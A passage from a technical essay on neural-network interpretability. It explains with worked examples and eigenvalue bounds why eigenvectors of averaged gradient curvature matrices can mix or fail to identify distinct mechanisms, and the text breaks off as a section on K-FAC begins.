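Let two mechanisms be the unit vectors v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (½, √3/2), which are 60° apart. Suppose half the inputs use only v₁ and the other half use only v₂, each with coefficient 1. Then Ḡ = ½(v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ). Since v₁·v₂ = ½, multiplying Ḡ by v₁ + v₂ gives 0.75(v₁ + v₂), and multiplying it by v₁ − v₂ gives 0.25(v₁ − v₂). The eigenvectors of Ḡ are therefore the sum and difference of the mechanisms. The sum lies along a line 30° from each mechanism, and the difference along a line 60° from each.

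Now let v₁ serve 90% of the inputs and v₂ only 10%. The averaged matrix is

Ḡ = [0.925 0.043; 0.043 0.075],

with eigenvalues of about 0.93 and 0.07. The first eigenvector lies about 3° from the frequent mechanism, but the second lies about 33° from the rare one. Making v₂ rarer still doesn't help much. The first eigenvector moves closer to v₁, and the second has to stay perpendicular to it, so the second eigenvector's error approaches 30° and never goes below that.

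Whether an error of 33° matters depends on how the eigenvector is used. A unit step along the second eigenvector changes the output by about 0.84 on the rare inputs and only 0.05 on the frequent ones, and about 97% of its average curvature comes from the rare inputs. The eigenvector would therefore work well for changing the rare behaviour with little effect on the frequent behaviour, but it is a poor description of which weights the rare mechanism uses.

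### Five directions in one plane

The average can lose more than this. Take five unit directions in a plane, 72° apart, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, and let each serve a fifth of the inputs. A unit vector at angle θ has the outer product

½[1 + cos 2θ, sin 2θ; sin 2θ, 1 − cos 2θ].

Doubling the five angles gives the corners of a pentagon again, in a different order, so the cosines and sines of the doubled angles each sum to zero. This leaves Ḡ = ½I, where I is the identity matrix on the plane.

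Every direction in the plane is now an eigenvector with eigenvalue ½, so the eigenvectors can't be used to identify the five mechanisms. Rotating the whole pentagon by any angle leaves Ḡ unchanged. Two perpendicular mechanisms that each apply to half the inputs would give the same matrix, so Ḡ determines the plane but not the directions of the mechanisms or how many there are. The same is true of the three directions at 120° in the previous section.

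Arrangements like these are efficient ways to share space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a measure of how much of a dimension each direction has to itself:

C_k = ‖v_k‖⁴ / Σⱼ(v_k·vⱼ)².

A direction orthogonal to all the others has C_k = 1. Each direction of the 60° pair has 0.8, and each direction of the pentagon has 0.4. The sum of the C_k cannot exceed the rank of V. The pentagon reaches this limit, since 5 × 0.4 = 2. In general, a set of directions reaches the limit only if it splits into orthogonal groups and if the outer products within each group add up to a multiple of the identity. If the directions are used equally, the average for a network that reached the limit would therefore contain no information about the directions inside a group.

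Small trained networks arrange features as directions in activation space that form pairs, triangles and pentagons. A pentagon in activation space doesn't imply one in parameter space. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey point out in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) that in one such network, with five features in two hidden dimensions, each weight matters to only one feature, because every feature has its own incoming and outgoing weights.

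### Many sets of mechanisms, one average

The eigenvectors are one choice among infinitely many that fit the same average. Suppose the coefficients are uncorrelated, in the sense that E[aⱼa_k] = 0 for every pair, as when no input uses two mechanisms. Scale each direction by the strength of its use, b_k = √(E[a_k²]) v_k, and let B be the matrix with these columns. Then Ḡ = BBᵀ. For any orthogonal K-by-K matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection),

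(BQ)(BQ)ᵀ = BQQᵀBᵀ = BBᵀ = Ḡ.

The columns of BQ are another set of K scaled directions with the same average, and every such set has this form for some Q. One choice of Q makes the columns orthogonal, and they are then the eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

In the 60° example with equal use, mixing b₁ and b₂ by a 45° rotation gives the eigenvectors of Ḡ. Mixing them by 15° gives two directions about 63° apart, one used on 62.5% of inputs and the other on 37.5%. A network with those two mechanisms would have the same Ḡ. Someone who knew that both mechanisms had unit strength and equal use could work out the original pair from Ḡ, but with three or more mechanisms this is not enough in general.

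Principal component analysis (PCA) has the same ambiguity. It finds the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, and diagonalising Ḡ for a single output is the same as applying PCA to the gradients without subtracting their mean. Both methods use only second moments (the average products of pairs of coordinates), which Q leaves unchanged.

Q does change how many directions each input needs. In the equal-use example, an input that used only v₁ has components of 0.87 and 0.5 along the two eigenvectors. Every input needs two directions when described by the eigenvectors, but only one when described by the true mechanisms. Methods that go beyond second moments can use this difference.

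Independent component analysis assumes that the coefficients are statistically independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. It usually begins by rescaling the data so that the second moments are equal in every direction, which leaves only a rotation to find. In the 60° example, this rescaling makes the two mechanisms perpendicular, each with length √2. The data's component along a direction at angle φ from the first mechanism then has mean square 1 for every φ, but its mean fourth power is 2(cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ), which is 2 along either mechanism and falls to 1 halfway between them. Maximizing the mean fourth power recovers both mechanisms, even though their coefficients are not independent here, since using one mechanism rules out using the other.

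Fourth powers can't pick out the five directions in the pentagon example, because their mean is 3/8 along every direction in the plane. The standard method also returns no more components than there are dimensions, so it could not return five. Sparse coding can, because it looks for a set of directions, possibly more than there are dimensions, such that each data point needs only a few of them. In the pentagon example, every gradient lies on one of five lines, so each input needs only one of five directions. Finding these directions requires the individual gradients, because averaging them loses the lines.

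Sparse coding can fail. If an input uses all five directions equally, they cancel and its gradient is zero, just as it is for an input that uses none. Shi and colleagues describe a case like this with three directions and stress that accurate reconstruction does not show that a method has found the true directions. They also report theoretical work in which sparse autoencoders, neural networks that perform a kind of sparse coding, recover the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

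### Why a network might share its weights

In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) deliberately stored many models in a single set of weights. Each model could be trained for thousands of steps without significantly disturbing the others. Interpretability researchers suspect that ordinary training does something similar. They call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and computation in superposition when it carries out more computations than it has neurons.

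*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a network that computes the logical AND of every pair of many on-off inputs, assuming that only a few inputs are on at once. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires only if at least two of them are on. To compute the AND of a pair, the network averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs. Each incoming weight therefore helps compute the ANDs of many pairs, one for each other input connected to the same neuron. The guarantee applies only to very large networks. For a million inputs, the growth term in the basic version of the formula for network size is about 25 billion neurons before any constant factor, which is still fewer than the 500 billion pairs.

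Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. This is far more than n, and close to the number of weights in a layer. The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a family, so a network built for one function may compute more.

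*Circuits in Superposition* extends the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small networks, or circuits, packed into one large network. It concludes that the number of circuits can grow roughly in proportion to the large network's parameter count if few are in use at once. Some of its mathematics was wrong because errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* fixes the construction and keeps the main conclusion.

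The repaired version copies each neuron of a small circuit onto S neurons of the large network and reads its value back as an average over the copies. Neurons from two different circuits may share at most one copy, so a conflict between them corrupts at most 1/S of the average. Signals from active circuits still leak into idle ones and return as noise in the next layer. An idle circuit's weights remain in place, so this noise grows with the total number of circuits, not just the number of active ones. ReLUs suppress most of the noise by outputting zero in neurons that no active circuit uses.

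Suppose a network with layers of D neurons contains T circuits of width d, and z of them are active at a time. The noise in the active circuits stays small if zTd²/D² is small. Avoiding large errors on every possible input is harder and limits T to about D²/(z²d²), ignoring constants and logarithms. If each circuit had its own neurons, T could be at most D/d.

This argument supports shared neurons better than shared weights. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the construction fits in 1,000 circuits of width 4 with S = 4, each neuron belongs to 16 circuits on average. Each circuit uses 16 × 16 = 256 of the million weights between two layers, so the average weight belongs to only 0.26 circuits. Two given circuits can have at most one in S² of their weights in common, about 6% here, because they share a weight only if they share the neurons at both its ends. Leakage aside, their gradients should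 therefore be much closer to perpendicular than to 60° apart. A packed network might produce many small overlaps between mechanisms and few large ones. How far small overlaps turn the eigenvectors depends on the gaps between the eigenvalues.

### How many directions there can be

Ḡ has at most D orthogonal eigenvectors, where D is the number of parameters, so if there are more than D mechanisms, diagonalising the average cannot give each mechanism its own eigenvector, even approximately.

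If each mechanism takes n parameters' worth of information to specify, D parameters can hold roughly D/n unrelated mechanisms. A feature in activation space only has to be present for later layers to read, but a mechanism has to perform a computation, and the weights must store the instructions for it. The number of mechanisms therefore can't grow exponentially with the dimension of parameter space, even though, as Chrisman and colleagues write, the number of nearly orthogonal directions does. *Circuits in Superposition* likewise states in a footnote that there can be no overcomplete basis of task vectors, meaning no set of working mechanisms larger than the dimension of parameter space.

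If there are fewer than D mechanisms and they are linearly independent, then each one has a direction that changes the output only on inputs that use it, because some vector is orthogonal to all the other v_k but not to this one. The pentagon has no such directions. Linearly independent mechanisms can still overlap, though, and averaging can then mix them in Ḡ, as it does for the 60° pair. A pentagon could also still occur within a small part of a network, since the limit on the number of mechanisms applies only to the whole.

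In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into rank-one matrices, each the outer product of two vectors. They allow more of these pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, but the pieces can still be linearly independent. A 10-by-10 matrix, for example, is a point in a 100-dimensional space, which has room for twenty independent rank-one pieces. From about 28 million parameters, the method found some 6,500 to 7,000 pieces that the model used. Shi and colleagues note that this count hardly changed when the method could choose from between half and four times the original number of pieces. If each piece is roughly a mechanism, the model has far fewer mechanisms than the 28 million or so that could be linearly independent.

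### What trained networks do

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a network with a small hidden layer learned to output the absolute values of its inputs. A separate circuit for each input would have needed two ReLU neurons per input, but the trained network shared neurons among inputs.

A later test case was misleading because its design accidentally mixed the inputs into the targets, as Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The test case, a network that Dan Braun and colleagues presented in 2025, seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, since its loss was lower than a network could achieve by handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest. This advantage grew with the strength of the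 mixing and vanished without it.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and varied the loss. With squared error, the network again learned half the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. When they moved one input's activity onto another's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. The sharing appeared at every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8.

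This network has a small version of the problem of too many directions. The gradient of one output with respect to the weights feeding it is the list of the 50 neurons' activations. If the behavioural loss is squared error, the part of Ḡ for those weights is the average outer product of this list with itself. A hundred inputs produce about a hundred different activation patterns, but a 50-by-50 matrix has only 50 orthogonal eigenvectors, too few for each pattern to have its own. The incoming weights are easier to separate because each input has its own set.

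These experiments don't settle what happens in language models, which train on cross-entropy rather than squared error or its fourth power. *Circuits in Superposition 2* reports preliminary experiments in which circuits used few neurons only after the researcher added noise to the inputs, to imitate what a later layer would receive. Those networks trained on squared error, which she warns lets a network place two circuits directly on top of each other. No method that looks for separate directions can tell apart mechanisms that have the same direction.

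The circuit theory is also hard to test on small networks. *Rotations in Superposition* reports an attempt with hand-written weights. According to a comment on it, the corrected theory works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. Superposition requires Td to be larger than D, so to meet both conditions, the large network's width D must be more than 250 times each circuit's width d.

Some evidence from larger models points towards sharing. Shi and colleagues discuss a report by Chris Olah and colleagues on the effective weights between features, which are found by projecting a weight matrix onto the features' directions. For one feature of a one-layer language model, the weights that belonged to the intended computation were about the same size as those caused by overlap with other features, so no size threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe the report as low-confidence.

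Evidence from GPT-2-small, an early language model, suggests instead that some mechanisms use largely separate weight directions. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) looked for the directions behind two facts, that Kobe Bryant played basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. Removing the directions for one fact made the model much less likely to name that sport and had little effect on the other. Two facts are a very small sample, though, and a network is more likely to separate facts about different athletes than many other mechanisms.

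### One value matrix for every input

Transformers share weights by design. Attention, the part that moves information between positions in a text, uses the same value matrix W on every input. It gives each earlier position j a weight αⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, forms the average x̄ = Σⱼ αⱼxⱼ of the vectors at those positions, and outputs Wx̄. If c is the vector of first-order effects that this output has on the network's prediction, the gradient with respect to W is

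c x̄ᵀ = Σⱼ αⱼ c xⱼᵀ.

This is the model from the start of the section. For a fixed c, each token vector contributes a direction c xⱼᵀ, and the attention weights are the coefficients.

Changing the attention pattern changes the gradient's direction, even if the text contains the same tokens. For two orthogonal token vectors of unit length, the gradient points along the first when it gets all the attention, and lies 45° from it when attention is split equally. Softmax attention gives every visible position a positive weight, so all these directions are co-active to some degree on every input. The coefficients are never negative, so their products cannot cancel in E[αⱼα_k]. The coupling stays small only when attention puts nearly all its weight on one position.

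Christensen and Smith encountered this problem when they adapted the method of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). That method splits weights into parts that sum to the originals, and each input should need only a few of the parts. The original version estimated a part's importance from one position at a time. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it would have to treat both occurrences of "bank" alike, although the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith added a small attention network to the method so that it could use context.

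They then decomposed a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the token after it. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed only one part each. The second layer's value matrix, which carries the identity of the copied token, needed eleven, with about five in use at a time. Since the vocabulary had 128 tokens, different tokens must share parts. The count of parts is consistent with either many overlapping mechanisms, one for each token, or a single copying mechanism that needs several dimensions.

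Each attention layer divides its work among separate units called heads, but splitting Ḡ by head wouldn't necessarily separate the mechanisms. Braun and colleagues found parts of their language model that span several heads and work together on recognisable computations. If those parts are the mechanisms, dividing Ḡ by head would split some of them, and a single head's block could still contain several that overlap.

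## How near-equal eigenvalues mix separate mechanisms

Suppose two groups of parameters, A and B, are never active together, so that Ḡ has an exact block for each. Diagonalising Ḡ may still give eigenvectors that combine the two groups.

We can write an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ as v = (v_A, v_B). Because the off-diagonal block is zero, the equation Ḡv = λv splits into Ḡ_AA v_A = λv_A and Ḡ_BB v_B = λv_B. If λ is an eigenvalue of only one block, the other part of v must be zero, so v lies in one group. If all the eigenvalues of Ḡ are distinct, this holds for every eigenvector. But if both blocks have the eigenvalue λ, with eigenvectors u_A and u_B, then every nonzero linear combination of u_A and u_B is also an eigenvector. Software may return any orthogonal pair in the plane they span.

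Exact ties are rare in practice. A near-tie and a little coupling are enough to cause the same trouble, though.

### The mixing angle

Take two mechanisms with orthogonal directions, average curvatures p₁ and p₂, and a coupling q between them, such as occasional co-activation produces. In their plane the averaged matrix is [p₁ q; q p₂]. Rotating the axes by an angle φ gives the new directions (cos φ, sin φ) and (−sin φ, cos φ), and the off-diagonal entry becomes

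q cos 2φ − ½(p₁ − p₂) sin 2φ.

The eigenvectors are the directions that make this entry zero, so

tan 2φ = 2q/(p₁ − p₂).

If q is positive, the leading eigenvector's angle from mechanism 1 is the solution between 0° and 90°. The angle depends on how large the coupling is compared with the gap between p₁ and p₂, so a coupling that is small compared with p₁ and p₂ can still mix the mechanisms substantially when the gap is small.

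In the two-parameter model, if x₁ and x₂ are each on for 1% of inputs, independently, then p₁ = p₂ = 0.010 and q = 0.0001. Holding p₂ and q at these values and varying p₁ gives:

| p₁ | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue | Leading eigenvector's angle from mechanism 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0200 | 0.02000 | 0.01000 | 0.6° |
| 0.0110 | 0.01101 | 0.00999 | 6° |
| 0.0102 | 0.01024 | 0.00996 | 22.5° |
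| 0.0100 | 0.01010 | 0.00990 | 45° |
| 0.0098 | 0.01004 | 0.00976 | 67.5° |
| 0.0090 | 0.01001 | 0.00899 | 84° |

The relative coupling is about 1% in every row but the first, and at p₁ = 0.010 it mixes the two mechanisms completely. A small change in the data can also change which mechanism dominates the leading eigenvector. For example, if 1.0% of questions use a football mechanism, the leading eigenvector is mostly chemistry when 1.1% of questions use a chemistry mechanism, but mostly football when that share drops to 0.9%.

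This is hard to detect from the eigenvalues alone. The distance between them is √((p₁ − p₂)² + 4q²), which never falls below 2q, so they approach each other and then move apart without meeting. The larger eigenvalue falls smoothly from 0.01101 to 0.01001 while its eigenvector turns by nearly 80°.

The mixing makes little difference to a method that uses Ḡ only to predict how much a parameter change affects the output. At p₁ = 0.010, every unit direction in the plane has a curvature between 0.0099 and 0.0101, so the method gets nearly the same answer whichever directions it uses. The mixing does matter to someone who interprets the individual eigenvectors as mechanisms.

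A small overlap between the mechanisms' directions has the same effect as a small rate of co-activation. Suppose no input uses both mechanisms, but their unit directions have a dot product c. In axes placed symmetrically about the two directions, the coupling is c(p₁ + p₂)/2, where p₁ and p₂ are now the rates at which inputs use each mechanism. With c = 0.01 and both rates near 0.010, the coupling is again 0.0001. The eigenvectors can still be equal mixtures of the two directions, even though those directions are within 0.6° of perpendicular.

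### Bounds for larger matrices

With many mechanisms there is no such simple formula, but the Davis-Kahan theorem, from 1970, limits how far an eigenvector can turn. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, state it for two symmetric matrices, M and M + E. Number the eigenvalues from the largest down, and write λⱼ for those of M and λ̂ⱼ for those of M + E. The angle θ between the two j-th eigenvectors then satisfies

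sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / min(|λ̂ⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ|, |λ̂ⱼ₊₁ − λⱼ|),

where ‖E‖ is the operator norm, the most by which E stretches any unit vector. The denominator must be positive. It also contains eigenvalues of both matrices, which is awkward when only one of them is known. The variant by Yu and colleagues avoids this at the price of a factor of two:

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

Its only condition is that λⱼ differs from both of its neighbours in M. (For the largest and smallest eigenvalues, the missing neighbour counts as infinitely far away.)

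The proof is short. Let v̂ be the j-th eigenvector of M + E, with length 1. Rearranging its eigenvalue equation gives

(M − λⱼI)v̂ = (λ̂ⱼ − λⱼ)v̂ − Ev̂.

The right-hand side has length at most 2‖E‖, because adding E moves no eigenvalue by more than ‖E‖. On the left, M − λⱼI sends the j-th eigenvector of M to zero and multiplies the length of any vector perpendicular to it by at least the gap. The part of v̂ perpendicular to that eigenvector has length sin θ, so the gap times sin θ is at most 2‖E‖.

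To apply this to coupling, let M be Ḡ with its off-diagonal blocks set to zero, and let E = Ḡ − M. At p₁ = 0.011, ‖E‖ is 0.0001 and the gap is 0.001, so the variant limits the angle to 11.5°. The original theorem, which uses the second eigenvalue of the coupled matrix, gives a limit of 5.7°, almost exactly the true angle. When the gap is 0.0002, the variant allows any angle, although the true angle is 22.5°.

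The norm of E depends on every coupling in the matrix. In the earlier example of a thousand mechanisms, each active on 1% of inputs, ‖E‖ is about 0.1, or about 0.006 if the couplings have random signs. Both values are probably far larger than the gaps between a thousand eigenvalues near 0.010. The bound then can't rule out that the eigenvectors mix, but this doesn't show that they do.

Separate mechanisms mix completely in one model from physics. *Active Learning of Spin Network Models* (Jiang, Sivak and Thomson, 2019) derives the Fisher matrix for a ring of p magnetic spins that tend to align with their neighbours, where the parameters are the strengths of the p links. When the links are equally strong, and strong enough for the paper's approximation to hold, every pair of links has a relative coupling of 1/(p − 1), or about 1% for a hundred links. As with the thousand mechanisms, the leading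 eigenvector is an equal mixture of all the links. The other p − 1 eigenvalues are equal, so any orthogonal set of directions perpendicular to the leading one can serve as their eigenvectors.

Jiang and colleagues want to estimate the link strengths from samples, and the best Fisher matrix for this is the identity. They apply two different magnetic fields to a ring of eight spins and pool the samples, which brings all the eigenvalues to around 1. This is excellent for estimating each link, but as with the pentagon, the eigenvectors can't be used to discover the links.

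### Sampling error

A researcher computes Ḡ from a finite number of inputs, and the difference from the average over the whole distribution acts as another perturbation E. Loukas (2017), in *How close are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the sample and actual covariance matrices?*, bounds the resulting overlap between a sample eigenvector i and a true eigenvector j. Under mild conditions, the chance that their dot product reaches t is at most

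(1/n) · (2kⱼ / (t|λᵢ − λⱼ|))²,

where n is the number of samples and kⱼ is larger when the data have rare, extreme values along direction j. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. Loukas also compared the principal components of 6,742 images of the digit 1 with those of random subsets of 10 to 1,000 images. A component from a subset overlapped mainly with true components whose eigenvalues were close to its own. Well-separated components needed far fewer images than the 784 pixels in each. The same pattern should hold for the gradients behind Ḡ.

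For the pair with p₁ = 0.011 and p₂ = 0.010, a sample of 10,000 inputs contains about 110 that use the first mechanism and 100 that use the second. The standard error of the difference in rates is 0.0014, larger than the difference, and in about a quarter of samples more inputs use the second mechanism than the first. The difference is twice its standard error only when the sample has more than 80,000 inputs.

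Climate researchers use a rule of thumb from Gerald North and colleagues for this problem, and *Variability modes in core flows inverted from geomagnetic field models* (2014) applies it to flows in the Earth's core. The sampling error of an eigenvalue λ is roughly λ√(2/n), and the rule treats neighbouring eigenvalues as equal if the gap between them is smaller than this error. Resolving a gap of 10% would then take 200 samples. But the formula suits data with a bell-shaped distribution, and a mechanism that is off for 99% of inputs doesn't produce such data. The relative error of its eigenvalue is close to 1/√(pn), where pn is the expected number of inputs that use the mechanism, so reducing the error to 10% takes 10,000 inputs instead of 200.

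Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, use a stricter test. They fit one Gaussian model in which two neighbouring eigenvalues are equal and another in which they differ, and penalise the second for its extra parameter​s. With 1,000 samples, the simpler model scores better whenever the relative gap (the difference divided by the larger eigenvalue) is below 21%. Other ways of choosing between the models gave thresholds of 10 to 20%. Their formula, which doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, gives a threshold of about 1% for a million samples. All but one of the classical datasets they examined had pairs below the threshold, some of them among the leading components that scientists usually interpret. These thresholds are probably too lenient for rarely used mechanisms, because the model is Gaussian. Using a relative gap is consistent with an earlier result for climate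 data. *On sampling errors in empirical orthogonal functions* (2005) finds that an eigenvector's error depends on the ratio of the two eigenvalues that mix.

If two mechanisms have orthogonal directions and are never co-active, sampling error can put their eigenvalues in the wrong order but can't mix their eigenvectors unless the eigenvalues are exactly equal. A cross term that is zero only because positive and negative terms cancel is much more fragile, because those terms never quite cancel in a finite sample. Szwagier and Pennec illustrate this with 25 samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian with equal variances and no correlation. The principal components point in a different direction in each sample, evenly spread around the circle.

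### Why the span can be stable

A small perturbation E to a matrix turns the eigenvector uᵢ towards uⱼ by about uᵢᵀEuⱼ/(λᵢ − λⱼ), which is large if the two eigenvalues are close. This turn doesn't change the plane that uᵢ and uⱼ span. Similarly, the span of a cluster of eigenvectors with close eigenvalues changes only when they turn towards eigenvectors outside the cluster, and the denominators for those turns are larger.

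Davis and Kahan originally stated their theorem for whole subspaces, to avoid the trouble with repeated eigenvalues, as *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains. For the span of the leading d eigenvectors, *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives a convenient form:

sin Θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λ_d − λ_{d+1}),

where Θ is the largest angle between the old span and the new one. The gaps inside the group don't appear. For a cluster in the middle of the spectrum, the version by Yu and colleagues requires a gap on both sides.

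If two mechanisms have curvature 0.010, a third has curvature 0.002, and ‖E‖ is 0.0001, the plane spanned by the first two can turn by at most 1.4°, but the eigenvectors inside it can lie at any angle. The plane still almost exactly contains both mechanisms, but the researcher can't tell from Ḡ which directions in the plane correspond to them.

Trained classifiers can have a leading group of this kind. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) trained small networks to classify points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, and found that the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a visible gap matched the number of classes. The span of such a group can be reliable even when its eigenvalues are nearly equal, as they can be for balanced classes, but only while the gap remains. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), which applies the theorem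 to networks during training, points out that the bound is the same whether noise or a weaker signal lies below the gap. When the gap closes, the dominant span rotates because another direction replaces its weakest one.

Szwagier and Pennec recommend interpreting the subspace instead of its individual components. They took 500 patches of 8 by 8 pixels from photographs of flowers and grouped the first five components into a pair and a triple. The single components were hard to interpret, but each group contained one smooth pattern at every orientation. They also suggest using varimax rotation, a standard technique, to search a subspace for directions with few large entries. On Ḡ this would help only if each mechanism used few weights in the stored coordinates. The per-input terms offer a more direct way to find the directions.

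### Crowding

If N eigenvalues lie in a fixed range, their average spacing is the width of the range divided by N − 1. Ten thousand mechanisms with curvatures between 0.001 and 0.011 therefore have an average spacing of about one millionth. If they are independently active and of the same kind as a and b in the two-parameter model, the coupling between two in the middle of the range is about 0.000036, which is 36 times the spacing. A mechanism in the middle of the range then has about 70 neighbours on each side that are close enough for each alone to turn its eigenvector by at least 22.5°.

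The combined effect of the couplings depends on their pattern. In this example the entry between mechanisms i and j is pᵢpⱼ, so an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has a component along mechanism i proportional to pᵢ/(pᵢ − pᵢ² − λ). The mechanisms whose values of pᵢ − pᵢ² are closest to λ therefore dominate the eigenvector. If λ falls midway between two neighboring values in an evenly spaced stretch, those two mechanisms account for about 81% of the eigenvector's squared length. Couplings with irregular signs lack this product form and can spread an eigenvector over many mechanisms.

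The eigenvalues of coupled matrices also tend not to be close together. The distance √((p₁ − p₂)² + 4q²) between two eigenvalues is zero only if both p₁ = p₂ and q = 0. For large random symmetric matrices, the distance s between neighbouring eigenvalues, in units of the average distance, has a density close to (πs/2)exp(−πs²/4). For independent eigenvalues, the density is exp(−s). Only 0.8% of distances are below a tenth of the average for the random matrices, compared with 9.5% for independent eigenvalues.

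*Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning* (Baskerville, Granziol and Keating, 2021) found the random-matrix pattern in the Hessians of several small networks, and in the Gauss-Newton matrix of one that predicts bicycle rentals. The pattern appeared in both trained and untrained networks. A follow-up, *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022), reports indirect evidence of the pattern in larger networks.

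This repulsion doesn't protect mechanisms from mixing, because coupling causes it. Eigenvalues from two uncoupled blocks can fall arbitrarily close together, so a matrix with many exactly separate blocks should have spacings distributed almost as if its eigenvalues were independent. The measurements are therefore evidence against these networks having many exactly separate blocks. They provide little evidence for or against approximate blocks, since couplings about as small as the average spacing are enough to produce repulsion.

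### Do unequal frequencies solve the problem?

One objection is that real mechanisms differ greatly in how often a network uses them and how strongly they affect the output, and both differences spread the eigenvalues out. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives some support for this. It reports that in trained image classifiers, the k-th largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was roughly proportional to 1/k, except for about the top ten. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) reports a similar pattern for the covariance of gradients, which is closer to the Fisher matrix. The largest eigenvalues are well separated, so their eigenvectors should be robust.

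The reply is weaker further down the spectrum. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/k, the gaps between them fall roughly as 1/k², and Xie and colleagues calculate that the bound on an eigenvector's rotation is 10,000 times looser at rank 1,000 than at rank 10. The relative gap, 1/(k + 1), is below Szwagier and Pennec's threshold from the fourth eigenvalue on with 1,000 samples, and from about the 95th with a million. At around rank 50, a relative coupling of 1% between neighbouring eigenvectors rotates them by 22.5°. *On the sample covariance matrix estimator of reduced effective rank population matrices* (2012) shows that, for covariance matrices in general, keeping only eigenvectors with large eigenvalues does not remove the need to check the gaps.

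An even wider spread of rates doesn't necessarily help. Suppose ten thousand mechanisms have rates ranging from one input in ten to one in a million, each a fixed percentage below the last. Neighbouring rates then differ by only 0.12%. Szwagier and Pennec make the same point about exponentially falling eigenvalues, which can look well spread on a plot but still have small relative gaps.

Whether these neighbours mix depends on where their coupling comes from. If they are active independently and have orthogonal directions, their relative coupling is about equal to the rate at which they are used, so it shrinks as they become rarer. Neighbours used on fewer than about one input in 1,700 mix at an angle of less than 22.5°, and at one in a million the angle is about 0.05°. The reply succeeds in this case, but it fails if the mechanisms share weights, because the overlap between their directions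 doesn't shrink as they become rarer. With a dot product of 0.01, neighbours mix at an angle of about 43° at every rate.

### Two checks

A researcher can test for sampling error by splitting the inputs into two random halves, computing the leading k eigenvectors from each, and taking the dot products between the two sets. The singular values of the resulting k-by-k matrix are the cosines of the angles between the two spans. *Eigenvector dynamics* (2012) uses these values to compare subspaces. If the individual eigenvectors match poorly but all the singular values are near 1, the likely cause is a cluster of near-equal eigenvalues, and only the span can be meaningfully interpreted. For comparison, two random k-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space would have an average squared singular value of k/D, which is tiny for a network.

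If k cuts through a cluster of eigenvalues, the span is unstable too. Where the spectrum has no clear gap, one remedy is to check whether a slightly larger set of eigenvectors from one half contains the span from the other. *Eigenvector dynamics under free addition* (2013) describes this kind of margin of extra eigenvectors.

Eigenvectors can agree between the halves and still mix mechanisms. At p₁ = p₂ = 0.010 and q = 0.0001, two halves of a hundred million inputs each would give the same equal mixture, because the coupling that causes it is a property of the distribution.

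Reweighting the data can expose such a mixture. *Orbits of monomials and factorization into products of linear forms* (Koiran and Ressayre, 2018) proves that if two n-by-n matrices M and N share a full set of eigenvectors, then every eigenvector of M + tN is an eigenvector of both, except for at most n(n − 1)/2 values of t. Let M and N be the averaged matrices for two parts of a dataset. If they share a full set of eigenvectors, almost any weighting breaks accidental ties between eigenvalues and gives the same directions. If an eigenvector keeps turning as t changes, even though its eigenvalue is well separated from the others, it can't be an eigenvector of both M and N.

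In the example with p₁ = p₂ = 0.010, doubling the weight of the inputs that use mechanism 1 reduces the angle between the leading eigenvector and that mechanism from 45° to about 1°. Doubling the weight of mechanism 2's inputs gives nearly the same two directions in the opposite order, so a researcher has to match eigenvectors from different weightings by direction, not rank. Choosing the weights requires some idea of which inputs use which mechanism, and the subject or source of a text may be a good enough guide. No weighting can align the eigenvectors with both mechanisms in the earlier pair, which are 60° apart.

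## Kronecker-factored averages and rarely used mechanisms

The full Ḡ of a large network is too large to store. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of Ḡ has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces that block with two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, which have two million entries in total. A researcher who wants curvature eigenvectors for a language model is therefore likely to use K-FAC's, which can differ from Ḡ's even in very simple cases.

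### How K-FAC averages

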